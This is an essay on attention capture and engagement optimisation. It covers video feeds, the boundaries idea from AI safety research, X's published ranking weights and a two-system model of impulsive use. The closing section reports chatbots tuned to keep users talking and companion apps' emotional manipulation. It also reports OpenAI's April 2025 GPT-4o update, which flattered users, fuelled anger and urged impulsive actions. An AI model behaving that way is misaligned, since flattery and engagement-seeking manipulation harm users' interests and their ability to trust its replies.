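# Attention Capture and Engagement Optimization as Intrusions on the Mind

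## Attention, engagement and personal boundaries

Attention capture means drawing or holding a person's attention in ways that bypass their intentions or continue after they have done what they set out to do. The term comes up mostly in arguments about social media feeds and, more recently, chatbots, because the companies behind them can measure how long people stay and keep adjusting the product until they stay longer. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether attention capture wrongs anyone, and about what kind of wrong it would be.

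Someone opens a video app in bed to watch a thirty-second clip that a friend sent. More clips play automatically, and after about twenty minutes and forty clips, the person puts the phone down and wishes they had stopped at the first. Watching gave them no false beliefs. They bought nothing, nobody threatened them, and they could have closed the app at any moment. It is hard to say what, if anything, somebody did to them.

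The case leaves out most of the usual complaints about the media, such as lies, propaganda and bad purchases. Any complaint that remains is about the attention itself. Twenty minutes on a single night is not much, but the total is very large. Newman (2026), in *Attention Capitalism*, a survey of how American law treats the trade in attention, cites an estimate that adults in the United States spent well over 700 billion hours on products of this kind in 2016. That is more than seven hours a day for each adult, so it presumably includes television and radio as well as phones.

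### Two kinds of attention

In the chapter *The Citizen is the Product*, James Williams (2018), a former Google employee, disputes the psychologist William James's claim that "everyone knows what attention is" and says that in reality no one does. A loose definition is enough to start with. Newman takes attention to be applying the mind to something, which involves not applying it to everything else. Attending to something therefore always means giving something up, even when the thing attended to is free. In Williams's example, people who spend an extra hour on social media give up sleep and the fresh feeling they would have had the next morning.

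Psychologists distinguish goal-directed attention, which follows what a person is trying to do, from stimulus-driven attention, which follows something in the surroundings that stands out. In Newman's example, a person looking for a restaurant types a query and scans the results, which is goal-directed. Their eyes then dart to a banner advertisement at the side of the screen, which is stimulus-driven.

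The distinction comes from laboratory work in which people search a display for a target, such as a circle among diamonds, while an irrelevant, brightly coloured item competes for their attention. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), in which 21 researchers set out to agree on the field's vocabulary, defines attentional capture as an involuntary shift of attention towards a stimulus that is not the target. It also recognises the influence of selection history, meaning that past experience, including past rewards, can steer attention independently of a person's current intentions and of how conspicuous the stimulus is. Someone who reaches for their phone because they have often found something good on it may be showing a related effect, though the experiments concern where people look in a display, not how they use their phones.

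The laboratory account of attention fits the forty clips only in part. Opening the app was goal-directed, and the movement and sound of the second clip may well have drawn attention in the stimulus-driven way. By the thirtieth, though, the person was interested rather than startled, and wanted to see how the clip ended, which is itself a very short-lived goal. The problem is that a string of these small goals crowded out the larger one of watching a single clip and going to sleep. Capture in the laboratory sense is over in a fraction of a second and concerns only how attention is drawn. The dispute over feeds also concerns how attention is held, so it needs the wider sense given at the start. Williams broadens the word "attention" for the same reason, to cover a person's ability to form larger aims and act on them.

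### Scarcity, resale and the engagement metric

The worry is older than the smartphone. In a 1971 essay on how to design organizations, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, the economist Herbert Simon told of neighbours who had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, one of each sex as it turned out. A world rich in rabbits, Simon observed, is a world poor in lettuce. Information likewise uses something up, namely the attention of the people who receive it, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon drew a conclusion about cost from this. Most of the cost of information falls on the recipient and not on the producer, and Simon liked to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they counted the time spent reading it. (The sums alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel.)

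Simon was fairly relaxed about this because he thought common sense protects people from the worst of their information environment. One of his own defences was a rule he learned from his father, never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. The rule puts a pause between the pitch and the decision. It is a good rule, but it depends on the salesman leaving, and in the opening case there is no pause unless the viewer creates one.

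The business built on scarce attention has grown since 1971. In *Blind Spot*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2019) describes "attention brokers", firms that attract people's attention and resell it to advertisers. By Newman's figures, Meta and X get about 90% of their revenue from such sales, and Google gets about 75%. Other things being equal, an attention broker earns more when people stay longer.

Wu also writes of "attentional theft", meaning the taking of attention from a captive audience. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Right to Attention in an Age of Distraction* (2017) retells a good example from the writer Matthew Crawford, who swiped a bank card at a grocery till and had to look at advertisements while waiting for the prompt to continue. The person with the forty clips was not captive in that way. They had picked up the phone themselves, so it is harder to justify calling what followed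 theft.

Part of the explanation must lie in how the clips were chosen. A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person, and the order to show them in, from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. It predicts from past behaviour how that person will respond to each item. The operator decides which response counts as a good one, and usually chooses some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. An engagement metric is a running count of such behaviour. Williams, in *The Faulty GPS* (2018), another chapter of the same book, recalls screens at work showing number of views, time on site, number of clicks and total conversions. Measured by watch time, the twenty minutes in bed are forty times as good as the thirty seconds the person had planned, and the regret isn't counted because it produces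 no click.

Williams objects that nobody has engagement metrics as a goal in life. People want to learn the piano or see more of their families, while the product team wants time on site, so the technology directs users toward goals they did not choose. Williams compares it to a satellite navigation device that any reasonable driver would return, because it finds the right address on the first trip, stops several streets short on the second and ends up miles away on the third.

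Williams's comparison proves less than he wants. A restaurant counts the meals it serves, and diners still do well enough, though that count is not their goal. A company's measure can differ from its customers' aims and still serve them, as long as customers benefit when it rises. The problem arises when the company can raise the number without benefiting customers, and how often that happens is an empirical question. The comparison also depends on having a destination. A driver enters an address and can tell on arrival if the directions were wrong, but many people open a feed with no particular goal. Williams grants this and says that the technology should then help them work out what they want, which is a much larger demand than accuracy. The person in the opening case wanted to watch one clip, so the comparison fits them better than it fits much ordinary scrolling.

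A critic also cannot object to the forty clips merely because they held the viewer's attention. Philosophical Disquisitions argues for a right to attentional protection, but concedes that the techniques that make an experience gripping are not bad in themselves. People are often happiest when something demanding absorbs them, and a designer who brings that about may have done them a favour.

### Boundaries around persons

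One candidate comes from AI safety research, where people have been looking for a minimal ethics that a powerful AI system could follow. Many of them think that giving such a system the whole of human values is hopelessly ambitious. Andrew Critch has suggested starting from boundaries. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* quotes his definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, so that what happens inside a region depends mostly on what is inside it, and outside events get in only by limited routes. The standard example is a cell membrane, and others are skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. The separation has to exist in the world whether or not anyone has made a rule about it, so Critch warns that the word does not mean just any constraint or social norm.

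David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, took up the idea as part of a larger plan for safe AI. The collection *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes davidad's favoured goal for an AI system, to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which davidad prefers because it requires far less than "human values" does. An AI system could respect a bacterium's boundary by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium preferred. The same might be true for people. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), an exchange with Chris Lakin, davidad describes the aim as formalising injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. Davidad does not claim that this would cover all of safety. Clean air and water, for instance, would need separate provision. Consent would need a place too, so that an AI guarding people's boundaries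 would not stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour.

The idea of a boundary is fairly easy to apply to bodies but harder to apply to minds, because minds depend on outside influence. Every conversation in some sense crosses the cognitive boundary, the line between a person's own thinking and the outside world. The listener ends up with thoughts they would not otherwise have had, and their attention is on the speaker while the conversation lasts. If every such effect counts as a violation, people violate one another all day long. A commenter on the forum post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* concluded that the boundary would then add nothing, because consent alone would separate acceptable influence from violation. If only extraordinary influences count, such as a drug slipped into a drink, the concept is defensible, but twenty minutes of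 video does not violate the boundary.

Another commenter on the same post asked davidad whether it pierces a boundary if one person speaks and distracts another, without any other contact. "Probably not," davidad answered, because ordinary speech reaches people through the senses in the usual way. Asked about showing someone an advertisement, davidad said "Maybe" and called this a weak point of the whole concept, which would need additional criteria for psychological harm. Boundaries alone may therefore not settle the case of the forty clips.

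The same difficulty arises with cells. Another commenter pointed out that viruses generally do not break into a cell by force. The cell lets them in, much as it lets in food, and it is hard to explain why only the virus counts as an invader without mentioning what is good for the cell or what it would prefer. The person in bed let the clips in as well. A comment under a related post, *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*, describes a membrane as a filter that an agent manages and adjusts, so someone who manipulates the agent can get it to admit harmful things. On that view, the clips matter less than whatever led the viewer to keep admitting them.

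### Three answers

One answer to the opening question is that the operator of the feed intruded on the viewer, and that this is a distinct kind of wrong. On this view, a person's attention is theirs to direct, and someone who takes control of it wrongs them even if every clip was truthful and harmless. This answer would place attention inside the cognitive boundary alongside belief. It also needs the most defense, because its proponents must explain how taking over a person's attention differs from merely interesting them.

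Others would say that the viewer was manipulated, and that no new category is needed. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness in them instead of giving them reasons. Nobody deceived the viewer, so the charge has to rest on exploitation. Williams argues in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light* that digital technologies "privilege our impulses over our intentions" and that designers increasingly build them to exploit psychological vulnerabilities. If this account is right, the complaint depends heavily on how the technology was designed. It would disappear if the same person had watched forty clips because each was excellent, with no trick to keep them there, whereas on the intrusion view it might remain.

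On the deflationary view, this was ordinary persuasion and ordinary exchange. People stay up too late reading novels and regret it, but no one accuses the novelist of wrongdoing. The viewer traded attention for forty clips. Newman calls such a trade barter and distinguishes it from cases like email spam, where the advertiser takes attention uninvited and gives nothing back. In a reply, the forum post's author, who wrote about formalizing safety, takes a similar view that in most everyday cases distracted people should become less distractible rather than blame anyone, though an airhorn in the ear is an exception.

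The comparison with a novelist works up to a point. A novel has the same pages for everyone and comes to an end, whereas a recommender system can choose the next clip based on how the viewer responded to the last one. The barter is also unusual, because in most trades both sides know roughly what they are giving up before they agree, while a viewer who opened the app for one clip agreed at most to thirty seconds. Newman uses the word "exchange" throughout but warns against reading it as "equally beneficial" or "purely voluntary".

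No single answer may cover the whole twenty minutes. The viewer might have watched the second clip because it started by itself, the tenth because it was funny, and the thirty-eighth for no reason they could give.

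## How feeds win and hold attention

The fortieth clip in a video feed came up because software scored it higher than the other clips it could have played. Outsiders used to have to guess how feeds calculated such scores. In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the working code of its "For You" feed and the numbers it runs on, and it has revised both several times since. X carries mostly short written posts, but video apps follow much the same steps.

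### From a stock of posts to a feed

X builds a person's feed when they open the app. Its software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code. X describes two main sources for these posts. Thunder supplies posts from accounts the person follows, and Phoenix searches for posts from accounts they don't follow. Filters remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

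A neural network, also called Phoenix, then estimates how the person will respond to each remaining post. It does not produce one overall estimate of interest or quality. It produces several dozen separate estimates, such as the probability that this person will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, along with the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

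score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The feed sorts the posts by score, makes some adjustments, keeps the top 50 and displays 35. The other 15 are spares in case later visibility checks remove any posts.

As the person scrolls, the app logs what they do. Recent actions go straight into the description of the viewer that Phoenix uses to find candidates, so someone who spends an evening watching boxing videos soon sees more boxing. The model's predictions change more slowly, as engineers retrain it on everyone's logged responses. Facebook works in a similar way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the models behind its recommendations "change frequently as the system learns and improves over time".

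A loop like this can favour provocation even if no one writes a rule telling it to. If angry posts draw more replies, a model trained on those replies will predict more of them for the next angry post, and the feed will rank that post higher. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), one researcher says that this has happened at X, to the benefit of populist and right-wing politicians. That was an opinion, though some audits of the feed have tested a similar claim.

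### Who sets the weights, and what they reward

The predictions come from data, but people at X choose the weights. Antipov (2026) gives the August values in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a Russian news report, and Social Media Today gives matching figures from a Business Insider reporter. The newest values, from a release around the start of December 2026, come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads every release with the help of the chatbot Claude.

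| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, newest release |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

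In August, a reply had a weight of 5, or 20 if the post was original and its author and the viewer followed each other.

Soon after the August release, people online divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers corrected them in a note added to the code. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Antipov adds that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Rare actions get large weights partly because they would otherwise barely affect the score, so the weights are not a reliable ranking of what X cares about most. Replies probably carry ten times the weight of likes both because X values conversation and because people reply far less often than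 they like posts.

Suppose a video app uses only two weights, 1 for finishing a clip and 5 for commenting on it. A viewer has a 0.7 chance of finishing a clip of two neighbours shouting about a parking space and a 0.10 chance of commenting on it. For a clip on how to fix a dripping tap, the chances are 0.5 and 0.03.

- Parking clip: 1 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.20
- Tap clip: 1 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.65

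The parking clip easily outranks the tap clip. Suppose the viewer, if asked the next day, would say the tap clip was the one worth watching. The formula has no term for that answer, and more accurate predictions would not help, since all four probabilities may already be exactly right.

With X's real weights, the gap could widen or close. The formula in the newest release includes a prediction of whether the viewer will finish a video, but its weight is zero. If only comments count, at August's weight of 5, the clips score 0.50 and 0.15, and the parking clip's lead grows from less than two to one to more than three to one. But "not interested" has a weight of −55.72, so that lead disappears once the viewer is about 0.6 percentage points more likely to choose it for the parking clip than for the tap clip.

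Dislike can therefore count heavily if people report it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, which examined an earlier version of the formula, welcomed the high weight on negative feedback for this reason but argued that more explicit controls would be far better. The feedback button does little for someone who enjoys an argument and regrets it later, because by then they have already commented and moved on.

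X has also begun to act against posts that push people to reply, share or click. In November 2026 it added labels for them, and according to its description of the reply label, "predicted replies are not counted" when the post is ranked. Mick found that the software now looks up these labels each time it builds a feed, but the public code lacks one last switch, so the rule may not yet be in force. It would presumably catch a post ending "tell me I'm wrong", but it might well miss the parking clip, which provokes people without asking them for anything.

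After computing the sum, X also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. When one author has several posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. X then moves similar posts apart. Antipov describes this last step as X giving up a little score for the sake of variety. That may be generous, since monotony also makes people leave, and a varied feed could keep them longer.

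Time has only a small explicit weight in the formula. In August, each second that the model expected a person to spend on a post added 0.004, so thirty seconds added 0.12, about as much as a 24% chance of a like. But such companies do tune their feeds for session length, along with engagement and return visits per day, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. They can do much of that tuning outside the formula, by trying different weights on different groups of users and keeping the set that does best. X has changed its weight for "not interested" four times since August, and the published numbers do not show what result X wanted.

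### When a longer session is a worse one

Advertising isn't the only cause of these problems, which can arise even at a company that wants only to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model of such a company. The company mistakenly infers what people want from what they do, as a host might keep refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it.

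Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having two decision-making systems. An impulsive system reacts to the item just shown, and a reflective system looks ahead and weighs the visit as a whole. Items arrive one at a time. After each one, the user feels an impulse to see another with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness". If the user feels that impulse, they continue automatically. The reflective system decides whether to leave only when the impulse is absent.

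While the reflective system is still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item, and it stays interested after each item with probability *q*. Viewing an item means giving up *W*, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead.

A session then has two phases. Reflective interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that the reflective system is ready to go, but the impulsive one may not be, and it keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These bring nothing and still cost *W* each. Adding the phases together gives:

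expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The problem lies entirely in the last term of each line, where moreishness makes the session longer and reduces its benefit. If *p* were zero and the content were worth the user's time, a longer-lasting interest would increase both the session's length and its benefit, and engagement would be a reasonable guide to what people want.

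Suppose, for illustration, that each item is worth 2, the alternative is worth 1, and *q* is 0.75, so that reflective interest lasts for four items.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items per session | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

As *p* rises, sessions double in length to eight items while the user's benefit falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, a user who can foresee the result stops opening the app, and session length drops to zero. A company tracking engagement would therefore see steady improvement until people deleted their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero benefit.

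If the company had instead left *p* at zero and found content that held reflective interest for longer, with *q* at 0.875, sessions would again last eight items, but the benefit would be 8. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company cannot tell from it alone whether a user is delighted or about to quit. An outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed in the user's interest, using only behavioural data, would end up promoting the same posts.

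In the model, a strong pull isn't always bad for the user. Content that grips people is often more enjoyable too, and Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case in which value rises with moreishness. If a rise of 0.1 in *p* also adds 0.1 to *v* in the example above, the user does best when *p* is 0.5. A session then lasts five items and brings a benefit of 5, compared with 4 when there is no pull. As *p* rises further, engagement keeps climbing to between eleven and twelve items, by which point the benefit is gone. Rising engagement is therefore good for the user only up to a point, and the session data don't show where that point is.

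Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. It takes the reflective system's preferences to be the person's real ones, and it treats anything watched after that system loses interest as worthless. This is more plausible for the thirty-eighth clip someone watches in bed than for the tenth, if the tenth was funny.

The model also assumes that people know, on average, how much time a visit will take. Suppose the person in bed had a reflective interest only in the friend's clip, and that watching thirty-nine more is typical. Then *p* is 0.975, and opening the app makes sense only if the friend's clip is worth forty times whatever else the viewer could do in the thirty seconds it lasts, which hardly any clip is. Either that night was unusual, or the viewer misjudges what opening the app leads to. If people do misjudge it, the model is too optimistic, because they can keep returning to sessions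 that leave them worse off.

### Audits of what the ranking selects

The model shows that people can engage more with a feed without benefiting more from it. Measurements are needed to tell whether this happens on a real platform, and most of the research so far has been on Twitter and X.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a newest-first list. The audit was preregistered, meaning that they set their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to an out-group, and users said that such posts made them feel worse about that out-group. Because the newest-first list doesn't depend on predicting users' reactions, the difference shows what ranking by engagement adds.

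A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), reached a compatible result by a different method, which Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes. A randomly selected group of 715 X users filled in a survey that placed each of them on a standard scale of 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which shows only posts from accounts they chose to follow, and in their "For You" feed, and compared both with the person's values. Posts that clashed with those values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that matched them.

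The explanation in the study's title is a tension within users. They look for posts they agree with but respond to posts that offend them, and the ranking is based on responses. This is close to the two-system model, except that the impulse is indignation rather than a craving for potato chips.

Another paper from the same group, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, suggests that ranking by engagement has little in common with ranking by users' stated values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-sorted feeds by the values that users said they wanted to see and compared the result with the engagement ranking. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.06, but individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so the engagement ranking matched some people's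 stated values fairly well and came closer to the opposite for others.

These findings make it hard to defend engagement as a stand-in for what people say they want, but they are weaker evidence that the feeds harm anyone. A post that clashes with someone's values may still be news they need. A person who cares about cruelty to animals, for example, might want to hear about a case of it even if it makes them miserable. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers worry a feed sorted by stated values could do little more than echo people's tastes. The studies also don't deal directly with time, and a feed that matched someone's values perfectly could still keep them up until two in the morning.

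### Changing the person

So far, the viewer's tastes have stayed fixed while the software searched for content that suits them. A feed can also raise engagement by changing the viewer so that their attention is easier to hold next time. After a month of clips about celebrity feuds, someone who never cared about them might know everyone involved and want to follow the story. Someone else might start reaching for their phone whenever they wait in a queue.

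Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately model a user who is the same at the end of a session as at the start. They point out that economists' models of addictive substances do include change in the user, since past consumption affects what a person later gets from using the substance and from going without it.

Their formulas still show what such a change could look like. Use might raise *p*, so that the impulsive system lets go less often. It might also lower *W*, the value of doing something else, if friends stop calling or the guitar goes out of tune. The second change is harder to spot. If the value of the alternatives is halved for the user in the table with *p* at 0.75 and a net benefit of 1, the net benefit of the app rises to 4.5. By this measure the app now does the user far more good, because their alternatives are worth less, even though the clips are no better and the user's life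 is poorer.

X's formula gives no direct reason to think that a ranking system would make its viewers more engageable. It scores each post by the predicted responses to that post, and has no term for how engageable the viewer will be later. The pressure to change viewers could come from the tests used to choose between versions of a feed. If a company keeps whichever version brings people back more often, one that instils a habit will beat one that doesn't, even if nobody at the company was thinking about habits. A system trained to maximise engagement over months, rather than post by post, would be under that pressure directly.

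It is hard to detect a feed changing someone's tastes, because the logs look the same whether it has or not. When someone watches more boxing in March than in January, the model may have detected an existing taste for boxing, or the feed may have created one. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the same person would have liked after two months of a different feed. People also pick up new tastes from friends, teachers and libraries, and are often glad of them, so a change in preferences isn't wrong in itself. But it would last longer than a lost evening. The person with the forty clips could put the phone down and be annoyed, but someone whose interests had shifted might see nothing to be annoyed about, because they would be judging the feed by their new interests.

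### Stopping points and return triggers

Ranking determines which clip comes next, while the interface determines whether the viewer has to do anything to get it and whether they are prompted to return after leaving. Several familiar features work by removing stopping points, which are natural breaks, such as the end of a page or an episode, where a person decides whether to go on.

Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page by loading new posts before the reader gets there. On older websites, a reader who reached the end had to decide whether to click for more. Autoplay similarly starts another video when one ends, without the viewer choosing it. Both features make continuing the default and remove the pause in which a person would decide whether to go on. Simon's rule about never signing in front of the salesman depended on such a pause.

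Notifications prompt people to return to an app after a session has ended, at a time set by the app. A streak, the count of consecutive days on which someone has used an app, can bring people back every day without a notification once they care about it, because missing a day resets the count to zero. The pressure to return grows with the count, since a person with 200 days has more to lose than a person with three, and it depends little on whether the app has anything worth seeing that day.

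Monge Roffarello and colleagues reviewed 43 papers on designs of this kind and identified eleven "attention capture damaging patterns", which exploit psychological vulnerabilities through deception or seduction. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Necessary Evil*, a study of how teenagers understand safety settings, summarise the review. Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications that pull people back are all on the list. So is pull-to-refresh, the downward swipe that reloads a feed and may or may not turn up something good. The uncertainty is the attraction, as it is with a slot machine. (On X the odds are sometimes poor. For three minutes after a feed loads, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a refresh can draw on the same pool of already scored posts.)

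The eleven patterns also include "guilty pleasure recommendations", which tempt each person with what they find hard to resist. This pattern depends on the ranking as much as on the interface, which suggests why the two are hard to judge separately. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with their party food example, in which a host who silently refills the salad bowl does no harm, but doing the same with the chips is a problem. Similarly, autoplay is convenient between the lectures of a course that someone wants to finish, but not between clips with a *p* of 0.975.

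In a more recent and much longer list, Dong and colleagues examined seventeen of the largest online platforms from a teenager's account and found 63 designs, with 583 instances in total, or about 34 per platform. They sorted the designs by whether they pressure, entice, trap or lull people into continuing. The increase from eleven designs to 63 doesn't measure how much platforms changed, because a list grows when its compilers divide things more finely, and this one came from inspecting platforms directly while the earlier one came from published papers. Both lists show that the designs are common, but not how much extra use a design causes. Any such list will also include some things that people are glad to have, like a message saying that a friend has replied.

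### Switching a feature off

Dong and colleagues describe a randomized experiment on Netflix in which disabling autoplay reduced daily viewing and session length. Participants disagreed about whether they wanted autoplay back. Some missed the convenience, and others had come to like the extra moment for reflection.

A fall in viewing is better evidence of what people wanted here than it would be after a price rise, because anyone who wanted the next episode could still get it by pressing a button. The lost viewing must have been worth less to people, at the moment of choice, than the effort of pressing that button, so they probably didn't want it very much.

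But people also fail to do things they would enjoy because starting takes a little effort, and a viewer who goes to bed when the video stops may simply be following a new default instead of the old one. The participants were divided, which suggests that both happen. In another study in the same summary, though, Netflix viewers said that they planned their viewing, limited the number of episodes and set alarms, but that autoplay and weak stopping cues still led them to watch more than they intended. Setting an alarm to limit one's own viewing is hard to interpret as anything but a considered preference to watch less.

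Researchers compared two ways of helping people manage their use of Chirp, a modified version of Twitter. Some users got tools outside the feed, including a dashboard showing their usage and prompts to close the app. Others got changes to the feed itself, including filters and a notice when they had run out of new posts, which gave the feed an end. Only the changes to the feed increased people's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what one is doing. Usage time stayed about the same in every condition.

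This finding and the Netflix result make it harder to justify measuring the problem in minutes. The Chirp users spent as much time as before but felt more in control of it. If the complaint about the forty clips is that the viewer stopped directing their own attention, the Chirp redesign may have partly addressed it without saving any time. A sceptic can reply, with evidence, that a feeling of control is easy to produce. Vaccaro and colleagues gave people feed controls, some that worked and some that acted at random, and both kinds made people feel more in control. A later replication found a smaller effect on satisfaction.

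Lukoff and colleagues found that autoplay and recommendations weakened YouTube users' sense of agency, while search and playlists supported more deliberate viewing. How much control people wanted depended on whether they had come with something specific in mind. An experimental app called SwitchTube therefore let viewers choose between a "Focus" mode and an "Explore" mode. Compared with an interface built around recommendations, the choice of modes improved agency and satisfaction, and people's viewing matched their goals better. Such a choice would have restored a stopping point for someone who picked up the phone to see one clip from a friend, with little inconvenience to someone browsing idly.

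## How chatbots keep people talking

A chatbot waits after each reply until the user types something, so every reply gives the user a chance to stop. In this respect it is easier to leave than a video feed with autoplay. Some people still talk to one for hours, probably in part because it writes each reply for the person who will read it. A feed can only choose among things other people have posted, and a clip plays the same way whether the viewer is bored, upset or trying to get to sleep. A chatbot can respond to any of these if the user mentions it.

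### How engagement gets into a chatbot

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, and it has been unusually open about what it wants from them. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how they trained a chatbot to keep conversations going. They started with a language model that they had fine-tuned on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. For each message from a user, the model drafted four replies. A second, smaller model, known as a reward model, scored the drafts, and the app showed the user the winner. The reward model had learned from millions of earlier exchanges, in which a reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it. Its score estimated a single probability:

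score = P(the user keeps talking, given this reply and the conversation so far)

This resembles how a feed ranks posts, except that the system makes one prediction instead of several dozen and chooses among four new drafts instead of a stock of existing posts. In tests on live users, the best version made conversations up to 70% longer on average. In a thirty-day test, the researchers also compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different, with using no reward model.

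| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most and did the least to bring people back. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests we should expect a gap like this, because a pull that prolongs one session doesn't give people a reason to start another. Chai could see the gap because it measured both. Return visits are a better sign of value to the user than long sessions, but still not a very good one, because people also come back out of habit.

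The labels record only whether someone stayed in the conversation, so a good joke, a compliment and an unfinished story all score well if they keep people typing. The procedure includes no instruction to flatter or plead.

Makers of general assistants describe other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. Before a launch, OpenAI tests the new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and their "usage patterns". Engagement can affect the launch decision even if it played no part in training, because a version that people use more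 may look better.

That is about all that is public on OpenAI's aims. The company does not say that it rewarded the model for retention, or how much usage patterns counted when it decided what to launch. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, point out that chatbot companies often say they do not optimise for time spent. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, say that language models are optimised for continuous engagement. But their own evidence comes from 18 people who use chatbots for emotional support, so they are inferring what companies want from how chatbots behave. They may be right, though the same behaviour could also come from training on the ratings of people who like friendly replies.

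Other inferences start from how the companies make money. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at six companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that people use, or that companies offer, as friends, partners or confidants. In 2025 PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Character.ai all sold premium extras, and the first three also carried advertisements. De Freitas and colleagues argue that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward longer engagement. This is fairly clear for advertising but less clear for a flat subscription, because every reply uses computing power that the company pays for, while subscribers pay the same however much they talk. The company needs subscribers to renew, and attachment to the chatbot can lead them to do so even if their sessions are short.

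Companies that make companion chatbots advertise the attachment, so there is less need to guess whether they intend it. Replika's slogan is "The AI companion who cares".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, much more sycophantic. OpenAI says the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

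OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also contributed.

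OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the sycophantic version of its model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the new version. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

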